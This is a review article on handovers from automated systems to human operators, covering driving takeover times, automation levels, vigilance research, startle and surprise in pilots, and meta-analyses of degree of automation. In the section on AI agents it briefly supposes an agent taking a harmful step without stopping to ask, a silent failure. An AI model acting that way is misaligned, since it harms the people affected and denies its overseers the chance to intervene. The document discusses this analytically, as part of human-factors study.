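# Handover from automated systems to human operators: time pressure, attention and the risks of the transition

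## What a handover is and how one unfolds

A handover is the transition in which control of a machine, or a decision, passes from an automated system to a person. Cars that steer themselves on motorways, aircraft on autopilot, power stations under automatic control and AI systems that carry out office work all rely on handovers, because each has limits and a person has to deal with situations beyond them. Psychologists and engineers have written about handovers since at least the early 1980s, at first mainly about those in aircraft and industrial plants. Research on cars grew steeply from about 2010, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint note in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026). The human side of the handover is known as the takeover. The main worry is that a person needs some seconds or minutes to notice, understand and act, and the situation may allow less time.

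A car drives itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while the driver plays Tetris on a tablet. Roadworks close the lane ahead, and the car's software cannot deal with them. The timings that follow come from *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, a driving simulator study of 60 people aged 20 to 76 by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath. Each timing is how long it took until nine in ten of the Tetris players had taken that step, so the driver in this example is slow.

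At zero seconds a tone sounds and a red symbol of hands and a steering wheel lights up. This is the takeover request, the signal to resume control. The driver first looks at the road after three to four seconds, when the car has travelled 100 to 133 metres. The driver also has to put down the tablet, and it takes six to seven seconds to get hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals. At seven to eight seconds the driver switches the automation off by pulling a lever or touching the brake. At eight seconds the car has travelled 267 metres since the tone. The driver first glances at the mirror and the speedometer at 12 to 15 seconds, and so has been in control for at least four seconds without checking what is behind the car or how fast it is going.

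The story is a composite, since no single driver was necessarily that slow at every step. People who had been steering all along also needed time to check their mirrors and speed, and the distracted drivers took up to five seconds longer. The simulation was forgiving, because the car kept its lane and distance until the driver switched the automation off. If nobody took over within ten seconds, the car stopped by itself, which happened in some cases.

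### From system limit to steady control

Most handovers follow a common sequence. The system reaches a limit or part of it fails, and it may or may not issue a takeover request. The person turns their attention to the road, the instruments or the screen, works out what is going on, chooses a response and carries it out. After some correction, control becomes stable.

Kuehn and colleagues group the reactions they measured into four classes: orientation (the eyes reach the road), readiness to act (hands and feet reach the controls), action (braking, steering or switching the automation off) and stabilisation of the vehicle. Eye trackers, cameras and pedal sensors can record all of these. Researchers cannot directly record how the driver works out the situation and chooses a response, so they infer these steps from signs such as a glance at the mirror.

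The driver has to rebuild situation awareness, the usual term for perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A person who no longer acts on a process and has lost track of its condition is "out of the loop". *When Context Dominates* (2026) links this state to the reading, gaming and phone calls that occupy people while a car drives itself.

The steps overlap, and drivers can be physically ready to take control before they fully understand the situation. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time drivers took to get ready at the controls barely changed across traffic situations, perhaps because the movement is largely reflexive. Sester, Vollrath and Cheng (2021), in *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication*, point to evidence that drivers still need more time after taking control to perceive everything relevant around them.

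### Time budget, takeover time and takeover quality

The time budget is the time between the takeover request, or the first sign of trouble, and the moment when it is too late to act. For a car approaching an obstacle, it equals the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's current speed. Gold, Damböck and colleagues point out in *Take over!* that sensor range therefore limits the time budget. With a sensor range of 200 metres, the budget is at most six seconds at 120 km/h and twelve at 60 km/h.

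Takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control input. The international standard on the subject has it end at "the start of manual driving", which some researchers read as hands on the wheel and others as the first conscious steering or braking. The definition here follows Liang and colleagues in using the conscious input. The usual thresholds, which Gold and colleagues set in their experiment, are a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent of the way; smaller movements only steady the car. A driver's takeover time also varies with time pressure. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers in a hurry.

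A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver felt rushed. Gold and Bengler point out in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* that a driver who steers or brakes has not necessarily judged the situation correctly. Researchers therefore separately measure takeover quality, which is how well the person controls the system after taking over. They look at crashes, how violently the car brakes or swerves, whether the driver checked the mirrors and blind spot, and whether the manoeuvre was the right one. They do not agree on how to score these. Some studies count a takeover as good if the car never came close to a collision. Other researchers object that drivers often keep that distance by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable for the people inside and risky for the car behind.

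A handover succeeds in time only if

detection + understanding + action + manoeuvre ≤ time budget.

Takeover time corresponds only roughly to the first three terms, because people sometimes act before they have understood the situation. Gold and colleagues call the time left for the manoeuvre the "remaining action time". To allow for it, Liang and colleagues propose that designers predict the driver's takeover time and add a "takeover buffer". They also warn against making the budget needlessly long, since drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

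At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres every second. The speed is realistic because an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit for automated lane-keeping systems to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to take over, about the average in the literature, the car travels 90 metres before the driver has done anything. In ten seconds it travels 333 metres.

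Suppose a crashed car blocks the lane and the driver brakes to a stop at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The stopping distance is v²/2a, here 33.3² divided by 14, or about 79 metres. With a takeover time of 2.7 seconds, a ten-second budget leaves 243 metres, which is easily enough, and a seven-second budget leaves 143 metres. A five-second budget leaves 77 metres, and the driver hits the crashed car at about 22 km/h. Swerving into the next lane may need less room, but the driver has to know that the lane is free. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, where a crash also blocked the lane, only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder.

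### Requested, forced and silent

How much of that budget a person gets to use depends on how the handover begins.

In a handover requested in advance, the system detects or predicts its limit and keeps working while the person gets ready. The Tetris player had this kind of handover. The system can predict some limits well ahead, such as the end of a stretch of motorway on which it is allowed to operate.

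When a handover is forced with no lead time, the person receives the warning and the task at the same moment. Gold and Bengler describe this for a system failure, where the driver has to start driving immediately. If the driver took as long to get oriented as in the opening example, nobody would be steering the car during that time.

In a silent failure, the system gives no signal, and the person has to detect the problem unaided. Suppose the automation misreads a lane marking and leaves the car pointing one degree off course. At 120 km/h, the car drifts sideways at about 0.6 metres a second. A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has 95 centimetres on each side, so it reaches the line after about 1.6 seconds. Because there is no takeover request, researchers have to time the response from the onset of the failure, and some people never respond. The timings from Kuehn and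 colleagues and from Gold and colleagues are of little use for such cases, since both teams told their participants that the system would flag every situation it could not handle.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, acknowledges that even a car that normally issues requests to take over may not issue one after a mechanical failure. Drivers can feel some mechanical failures, such as a burst tyre, without being alerted, but they can't feel the system misreading a lane marking.

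Drivers also take control because they want to. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) treats these discretionary takeovers separately from mandatory ones. Discretionary takeovers carry less risk from time pressure because the driver chooses when to take over.

### Levels of driving automation

The kinds of handover that can occur in a car depend largely on its level of automation. The common scale comes from ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), also known by its SAE number, J3016. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the scale for the public.

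| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Where a handover can arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The person; the system only warns or intervenes for a moment | The person | Nowhere |
| 1, driver assistance | The person; the system steers or controls speed | The person | When the assistance stops |
| 2, partial automation | The system steers and controls speed; the person remains responsible | The person, throughout | At any moment, possibly without warning |
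| 3, conditional automation | The system, under set conditions | The system; the person stays available | Usually after a takeover request |
| 4, high automation | The system, within a limited area or set of conditions | The system | Safety does not depend on a handover to an occupant |
| 5, full automation | The system, everywhere | The system | Safety does not depend on a handover to an occupant |

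For handovers, the important boundary runs between Level 2 and Level 3. NHTSA's summary for Level 2 is "You drive, you monitor", and UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, which EUR-Lex publishes, likewise leaves responsibility with the driver. An older set of NHTSA definitions, preserved in IT Law Wiki's *Automated vehicle*, stated outright that a Level 2 system can give up control with no advance warning. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond to a request. If nobody responds, the car needs a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane. (German researchers of the 2010s called this level "highly automated", hence the titles of several studies.)

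These levels describe roles, which people do not always perform. ISO/SAE state that a driver who fails to watch the road still has the role of driver. This convention lets a car be classified by its design, but it does not ensure that a Level 2 driver will be looking at the road when the system disengages. Watching the road does not remove the whole delay either. In the study by Kuehn and colleagues, people who only had to monitor the automation, on drives of about five minutes, still reacted later than people who were steering.

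### Aircraft, control rooms and AI agents

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold an altitude, heading or route that the crew has entered. It disconnects when the pilot switches it off, or by itself, for instance when its sensors deliver contradictory data. A warning sounds and someone has to fly by hand immediately, so an unplanned disconnection is a forced handover. At cruising height, the crew usually has longer than a driver before a mistake becomes irreversible, but they may have no idea why the autopilot disconnected.

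A control-room operator supervises a process such as a power station, a refinery or an electricity grid. Automatic controllers keep temperatures, pressures and flows within set bounds, while the operator reads displays, answers alarms and steps in when the controllers cannot do so. The operator may have minutes or hours to take over, and many plants can shut down automatically. The operator spends most of the takeover working out what is wrong, sometimes with dozens of alarms active at once.

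An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that uses software tools to do a job in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. It "stops and asks" when it halts before a step and displays a question or a request for permission. Often nothing gets worse while it waits, so the pause works as a fallback manoeuvre. The person still needs time to understand the situation, and may have to reconstruct forty earlier steps to judge the next one. If the agent takes a harmful step without stopping, the result is a silent failure.

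These differences limit how far a finding from one field applies in another. Gold and Bengler considered aviation results to be of very limited use for roads, because road users are more varied, other traffic is denser and time is more critical. The same caution applies when using findings about cars to understand AI agents, since the sequence of a handover carries over well enough but the number of seconds it takes in a car does not.

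### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of attention and control explain why a takeover should be slow and predict what would make it slower, but they do not establish how many seconds an operator needs to take over safely. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, for example by changing only how often a machine fails. However, experimenters usually have to make failures far more common than they are in real use to observe any within an hour.

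Simulators let researchers stage a crash without hurting anyone and repeat it exactly. But participants know that something is likely to happen, and they improve with practice. Gold and Bengler found that takeover times and quality improved when people met a similar situation a second time. Researchers also disagree about how well simulator times match those on real roads. Kuehn and colleagues cite studies in which simulator times correlate well with times in real vehicles. Liang and colleagues report a substantial gap, with an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the literature against 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. Both findings could be right, since simulator times could rank conditions correctly and still be too long. The two averages also come from different drivers and different triggers, so the simulator may not be the cause of the gap. Takeover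 times also have a long tail, so a time budget based on the average leaves some slower drivers without enough time.

Records from cars in everyday use show what people do after months with a system, when it is no longer new and no experimenter is present. They seldom show how much time a driver had or what the driver had understood. Accident investigators can often reconstruct both in detail for a single handover, but they cannot tell how common such failures are, because a handover that goes well rarely prompts an inquiry. Standards and regulations specify how much time and warning a designer has to provide, which may differ from how much a person needs.

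## Theories of why a person watching a machine is slow to take over

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people are slow to take over from a machine, and much of the debate goes back to a five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation*. In it, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the human operator's problems instead of removing them. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

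### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and also has to check that the automatic controls are working and take over if they are not. Because the operator now mostly watches the plant instead of controlling it, they lose practice and a feel for its current state. When they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge reasoned that the operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be neither. Better automation makes this worse because it leaves fewer occasions to practise. She therefore expected the most successful systems to need the greatest investment in operator training.

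Each premise can be true or false independently of the others. The premise that people take over mainly in abnormal conditions concerns how designers divide the work, and researchers can check it against records of real handovers. It does not hold for every handover, since a car hands over in ordinary traffic when it reaches the end of the stretch of motorway where it is permitted to drive itself. Experiments can test the psychological premises: that unused skills fade, that people lose track of a process they are not controlling, that nobody can watch an uneventful display attentively for long, and that people solve problems less well under time pressure.

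Bainbridge argues, more from reasoning than from data, that the human monitor has "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, the person cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor check. Her argument assumes that checking a decision is about as hard as making it, but checking is often much easier. For example, a driver can see that the car is leaving its lane without being able to reproduce the software's calculations.

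The argument concerns what happens once a handover is under way, so even if every premise is true, automation may still make a system safer overall. If automation cuts the number of dangerous situations to a tenth, and people's worse handling doubles the harm from each one that remains, the total harm falls to a fifth.

Faster and more reliable technology has not solved the problem, according to *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which used case studies from three fields. Case studies can show that the problem persists, but not how common it is.

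### Vigilance

Bainbridge took the limit on attention from Norman Mackworth, who began studying in 1943 why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's watchers became less reliable but kept detecting signals, so Bainbridge overstated the result when she wrote that effective visual attention is impossible beyond about half an hour.

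Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in people's vigilance, whereas urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still do not agree on the cause. In the depletion account, as described in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, watching is hard mental work that drains a limited pool of attention, which people cannot keep refilling. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which harder tasks produced a steeper decline, and others in which lack of sleep made it worse. Underload accounts hold instead that watching is dull, and that bored people carry on mechanically while their attention turns to their own thoughts. This fits experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on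 two tasks at once, and reported more off-task thoughts as time went on.

Rewards can help separate the underload and depletion theories. If watchers are bored, a reward should restore their attention, but if they have used up a limited resource, they should need rest. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the prospect of money can reduce the decline in attention over time, which favours underload. However, Hemmerich and colleagues describe the benefit of rewards as brief, and a defender of depletion could reply that people were drawing on a reserve.

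Newer theories combine ideas from both camps. In the resource-control account, the amount of attention stays constant but the person's control over it weakens, so it drifts towards mind-wandering. In opportunity-cost models, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing to watch against the benefit of doing or thinking about something else. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline in performance. They also highlight two new studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline, which is hard to explain by depletion alone.

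Researchers also disagree about why watchers miss signals. A watcher may have become worse at telling signals from background, may want stronger evidence before reporting one, or may have stopped paying attention altogether. Researchers have argued over the first two explanations since 1963, and Klein and Feltmate note that a spell of inattention can look like a mixture of both in the data. Recent analyses reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues point to greater caution and lapses of attention more than to poorer perception. A cautious driver would see the car drifting sideways and wait to be sure, while a driver whose attention has lapsed might not notice the drift, even with eyes on the road.

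Hemmerich and colleagues also separate "executive" vigilance, the ability to pick out a rare signal among many similar events, from "arousal" vigilance, the ability to respond quickly to a signal that always requires the same response. Noticing a silent failure mainly requires executive vigilance. Responding to a takeover request is closer to arousal vigilance, at least until the driver has to decide what to do. People can therefore be slow to respond even when an alarm means they don't have to search for the failure.

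Peter Hancock objects that experimenters create the decline in vigilance themselves by forcing people to keep a pointless watch. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have found similar declines. But they also cite a study of mammogram reading, where a miss matters a great deal, that found no decline over time in readers' ability to detect signs of cancer.

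A decline over half an hour probably doesn't explain the late reactions that Kuehn and colleagues measured after about five minutes of monitoring. Something else seems to slow people down soon after they stop steering.

### Losing track and losing skill

The usual explanation is a loss of situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, set out the standard theory in the 1990s, dividing situation awareness into three levels called perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a driver perceives brake lights ahead and a lorry in the mirror, comprehends that the lane is blocked and the lorry is gaining, and projects that the gap in the next lane will close within three seconds. Each level builds largely on the one before, so a driver who looks up late may see the brake lights at once and still not know whether it is safe to swerve.

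Steering keeps this picture up to date almost as a by-product, because the driver has to look where the car is going and feels the result of each correction. A person who only monitors lacks that physical involvement and finds it harder to follow the system's state, according to *Distraction, inattention and monitoring*, a keynote on aviation research. Monitoring also leaves room for other activities. Vigilance may also play a part, since *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes drivers whose vigilance has declined as likely to stop monitoring and do something else.

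Bainbridge had described much the same problem in control rooms. Experienced operators keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions about the plant, rather than a list of readings. She called this "working storage". It takes time to build up, and operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act immediately can't do this and must decide on minimal information. A driver may be able to work out what is happening in seconds, because a motorway scene depends less on earlier events than a chemical batch does, but the same difficulty arises if the driver has even less time than that.

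Automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a pipe leaks and a controller keeps opening a valve to hold the pressure steady. The pressure reading stays normal until the valve is fully open, and then it falls. By the time the operator takes over, the controller has used up the margin for correction. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

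Situation awareness can become a circular explanation. If researchers infer from a bad takeover that the driver had lost awareness, they can't then use that loss to explain the takeover. They need to measure awareness separately, for instance by freezing a simulation without warning and asking drivers what was around them.

Skill fades over a longer period. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments because they know how it will respond, while beginners make the output swing back and forth around the target. An operator who is out of practice can't make the whole correction at once and has to wait to see the effect of each adjustment. If the response looks odd, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or the correction was misjudged, and each further adjustment adds work.

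Operators also find it harder to recall the knowledge they need for diagnosis, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, relying on skills their successors would never acquire. Refresher training for veterans would not solve that failure to learn. Her evidence that skills fade was weaker than her evidence that experts and beginners differ, since she cited no study that followed the same operators over time. Experimenters have since examined whether skills fade in airline pilots.

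### Startle and surprise

Even a practised pilot who is paying attention and following the situation might freeze or pull the controls the wrong way when an alarm sounds. Aviation psychologists attribute such reactions to startle and surprise, which people often treat as the same thing.

Startle is a bodily and emotional response to something abrupt, intense and threatening. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reflex that occurs within about a tenth of a second, in which people blink, raise their shoulders and bend their elbows. If the threat persists, their heartbeat and breathing speed up, and they focus on the threat at the expense of deliberate thought.

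Surprise is the response to an event that does not fit what the person believed was happening. It interrupts routine action and forces the person to find a new explanation, which is called reframing. Reframing takes effort and deliberate thought, which stress disrupts. Being startled and surprised at the same time should therefore be worst, because the pilot has to work out what is going on when least able to do so.

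Startle and surprise can occur separately. Chen and colleagues designed flights to produce different mixtures of the two. In one, lightning struck the aircraft with a flash and loud thunder after the weather report had mentioned thunderstorms, which should startle pilots without surprising them much. In another, the main flight display quietly turned black, which should surprise pilots without startling them much.

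Each of 26 professional pilots flew eight such scenarios in a moving simulator. They also listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even, so that slow answers would reveal a shortage of mental capacity. The more startled the pilots reported being, the more slowly they answered. The researchers found no significant link between surprise and the speed of the answers.

This supports the idea that startle slows thinking, but the pilots had instructions to put flying first, and slower clicking does not necessarily mean they flew worse. When Chen and colleagues compared whole scenarios, the link with startle disappeared, apparently because differences in workload and manual control outweighed it. The result for surprise is weak evidence that surprise is harmless, because pilots in such an experiment expect something to go wrong. The researchers call for more realistic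 ways to induce surprise.

Outside the simulator, surprise seems to be more common than startle. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System received 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle from 1994 to 2013, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise effects*. These figures depend on which incidents people report and how they describe them, and cannot show which response does more harm.

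### When rare checks are reasonable

The psychologist Neville Moray argued that someone with other work to do should look only rarely at a system that rarely fails, because each look takes time from something else. Even an ideal monitor would miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove that the person was complacent. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that the person looked less often.

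Suppose an operator needs two seconds to check an automatic controller. Once in 100 hours (360,000 seconds) the controller silently drifts out of range, and each second of delay in noticing costs as much as 100 seconds of lost work. If the operator checks every T seconds, the checks cost 2/T seconds of work per second. A drift goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, which adds (100 × T/2)/360,000. The sum is smallest when

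T = √(2 × 2 × 360,000 / 100) = 120 seconds.

If drifts were a hundred times rarer, the best interval would be ten times as long, or 20 minutes.

Suppose the controller can also fail in a way that leaves only six seconds to notice, and does so once in 10,000 hours. An operator who looks every two minutes has a 6 in 120 chance of noticing in time, or 5 percent. To catch all of these failures, the operator would have to look every six seconds. That would take up a third of the working day, or about 3,300 hours of attention per failure.

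The operator is right to look every two minutes, and miss the failure 19 times out of 20, if it only spoils a batch of product. If it could kill someone, two-minute checks are too infrequent, and 3,300 hours of checking may well be justified. But the operator would have to glance over every six seconds, and could do so for five years without seeing such a failure. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

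*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a benchmark of this kind to a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others. However, they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring. In this model, unlike in the example above, the ideal pattern of looking did not depend on the automation's reliability. Whether people are judged complacent can therefore depend on the benchmark's assumptions.

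### The objection that variability is not a defect

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to how human factors, the study of how people work with machines, frames the problem. In their view, the field has measured people against machines since the 1950s and treated human variability as a fault to remove through training, procedures, design or more automation. They argue that systems work largely because people vary what they do. Real work always differs from the work designers imagine and plan for, and people adapt to make up the difference.

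Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from heart surgery. When hospitals introduced a new patient monitor, anaesthetic teams found that they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure with its default settings. They worked out an elaborate set-up routine, repeated it before every operation and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software that the pilots did not know about pushed the nose down. No procedure described what the pilots needed to do, and they had been given no chance to prepare.

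Applied to handovers, the objection is that calling a person "slow to take over" measures them against the machine's timetable. A designer could describe the same eight-second delay as eight seconds of warning that the machine failed to give. Bainbridge would have agreed with part of this, since she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

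The objection is persuasive about where to look for remedies, and it suggests that researchers should also count the takeovers in which improvisation prevented an accident, but it does less to explain delays. Hollnagel and Dekker give examples of helpful variability but do not measure how often it helps and how often it harms. People may rescue a system that its designers misjudged by varying what they do, but when the time available is fixed, it is dangerous for their response times to vary.

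### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Takeovers should be late or poor | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | After a long and demanding watch | A reward restores detection as fully and lastingly as rest |
| Underload and mind-wandering | After a long and dull watch | A more varied or interesting task brings no improvement |
| Out of the loop | After even a few minutes without control, especially in complex situations | People who were monitoring do as well as people who were in control |
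| Skill decay | After months without practice, even with full attention and ample warning | People who rarely practise control the system as smoothly as those who often do |
| Startle | When the onset is abrupt and threatening | The same fault causes equal trouble when it begins gently |
| Surprise | When the fault contradicts what the person believes, even if it begins quietly | People who expect the fault handle it no better |
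| Optimal sampling | When failures are rare, fast and silent and other work is pressing | People check no more often when failures become more frequent or costly |

A single late takeover is rarely enough to show which theory is right. A driver who misses a silent failure after an hour on the motorway could be bored, out of the loop or dividing attention sensibly. Lost awareness and lost skill are among the easier explanations to tell apart, because a longer warning should give a driver time to work out what is happening on the road but should do little to help one who has forgotten how hard to steer.

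## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation

Norman Mackworth's clock test, which he published in 1948, is the starting point for most laboratory work on how well people monitor machines.

### Watching for rare signals

According to the book *Workload Transition*, the radar observers whose lapses prompted Mackworth's test were well trained and had every reason to try hard. Mackworth built a simulated display on which a clock hand sometimes made a double jump, and he knew exactly when each of these signals appeared. As time went on, his watchers missed more of the double jumps and took longer to report the ones they noticed. Breaks, feedback and shorter watches helped, and so did amphetamines for a while.

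The clock test involves no automation and gives the watcher nothing to take over, so it covers only the detection step of a takeover. In 2018 Eric Greenlee and colleagues used a driving simulator instead. Participants watched the road for hazards while the simulator drove itself for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which is more consistent with monitoring being tiring than with it being merely boring.

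Participants in such a study have nothing to do except watch. Drivers on a real road can look at the scenery or pick up a phone, and researchers disagree about how strongly automation encourages this. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the findings they set out to combine as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation on, and others did not. Results for mental workload also conflict.

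### Watching a machine while doing other work

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a desktop flight simulation while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions without giving any sign, and the participants were supposed to catch them.

The researchers varied how reliable the automated routine was. For some participants, it caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share changed over time. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with varying reliability. When monitoring was the only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

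The single-task result suggests that participants could see the failures but were attending to the tracking and fuel tasks. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's finding that people got worse even with only one task, but his sessions lasted two hours rather than half an hour, and his signal, a double jump of a clock hand, lasted only a moment.

Parasuraman and colleagues took their results as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Moray's argument about rare checks implies that a low detection rate is not enough to show this. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence. People in the constant-reliability groups did worse even though some of them had a routine that failed often, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. A machine that behaves the same way for 20 minutes may give people less reason to keep checking how well it works.

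### Deciding after an aid fails

After noticing a failure, an operator still has to take over the task. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this stage using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision, helped participants make choices. They varied how much of the deciding the program did. Then the program failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

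In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had left more of the task to the program had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after it failed. Their workload ratings did not change consistently with the amount of automation, which counts against the explanation that the slower people were more tired or overloaded. Endsley and Kiris measured awareness separately from decision time, so they did not have to infer lost awareness from a bad takeover, which would have been circular. Lower awareness and slower decisions were still only correlated, and more automation could have caused each separately, for example if people needed a moment to get back into the habit of deciding.

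Endsley and Kiris found that people who kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness. This encouraged designers to choose intermediate levels of automation, in the hope of getting most of the benefit while keeping the person involved.

### The trade-off across 18 experiments

Other researchers ran similar comparisons, often with few participants, and got conflicting results. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 of these experiments. The meta-analysis tested whether more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes it worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

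The meta-analysis compared degrees of automation using four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, an automated system might draw attention to a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

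Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the analysts used rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, giving equal ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation. After a failure, people with the lowest degree do best and the other two groups tie. There are three pairs of conditions. In two of them more automation goes with worse performance, and the third is a tie, so

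τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

The meta-analysis averaged these values over all the experiments that had measured the same thing.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Main task by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
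| Other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported. The loss of performance after a breakdown is less certain, since five of the nine experiments found it, three found almost no effect and one found the opposite. The analysts also tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. Testing in both directions would raise the p-values to about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness. Because tau uses only the order of the conditions, a value of −1 could mean that people were half a second slower or that they lost control completely.

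The most influential result concerns a boundary between the second stage of automation, which only helps people understand a situation, and the third, which also chooses what to do. In six experiments that compared the two, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The analysts suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and that they lose this awareness when the machine chooses for them. They advised keeping people involved in decisions wherever a bad takeover would have serious consequences, and doubted that any intermediate degree of automation brings benefits without drawbacks.

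The figure of −0.90 appears to be the average of only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1. Both came from the same group of researchers in Berlin. The other four experiments did not measure how people managed by hand after a breakdown. The idea is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's findings, but two experiments are weak evidence for a general design rule.

### Nuclear crews and the missing trade-off

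The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same predictions with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, using a manual procedure and three degrees of support from a computerised one. During each scenario, a valve stuck open.

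The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report that the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in awareness not explained by other factors (partial eta squared = 0.30). They regard this as a large effect, although the p-value was only 0.05. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with the valve or reduce their workload.

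Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, mainly because the valve failed while the automated procedure kept working. The effect concerns people whose aid stops working or gives wrong advice. A crew whose aid still works could well find a stuck valve more easily with more help. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

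The experiment is still relevant to handovers, even though the objection about the valve is right about the theory. Operators often have to step in because something in the plant has broken while the automation is working as designed, as in Bainbridge's problem of a controller that hides a fault. The 18 experiments provide little evidence about such cases, and the nuclear experiment provides little about what a crew does when a procedure system it relies on starts to recommend the wrong steps.

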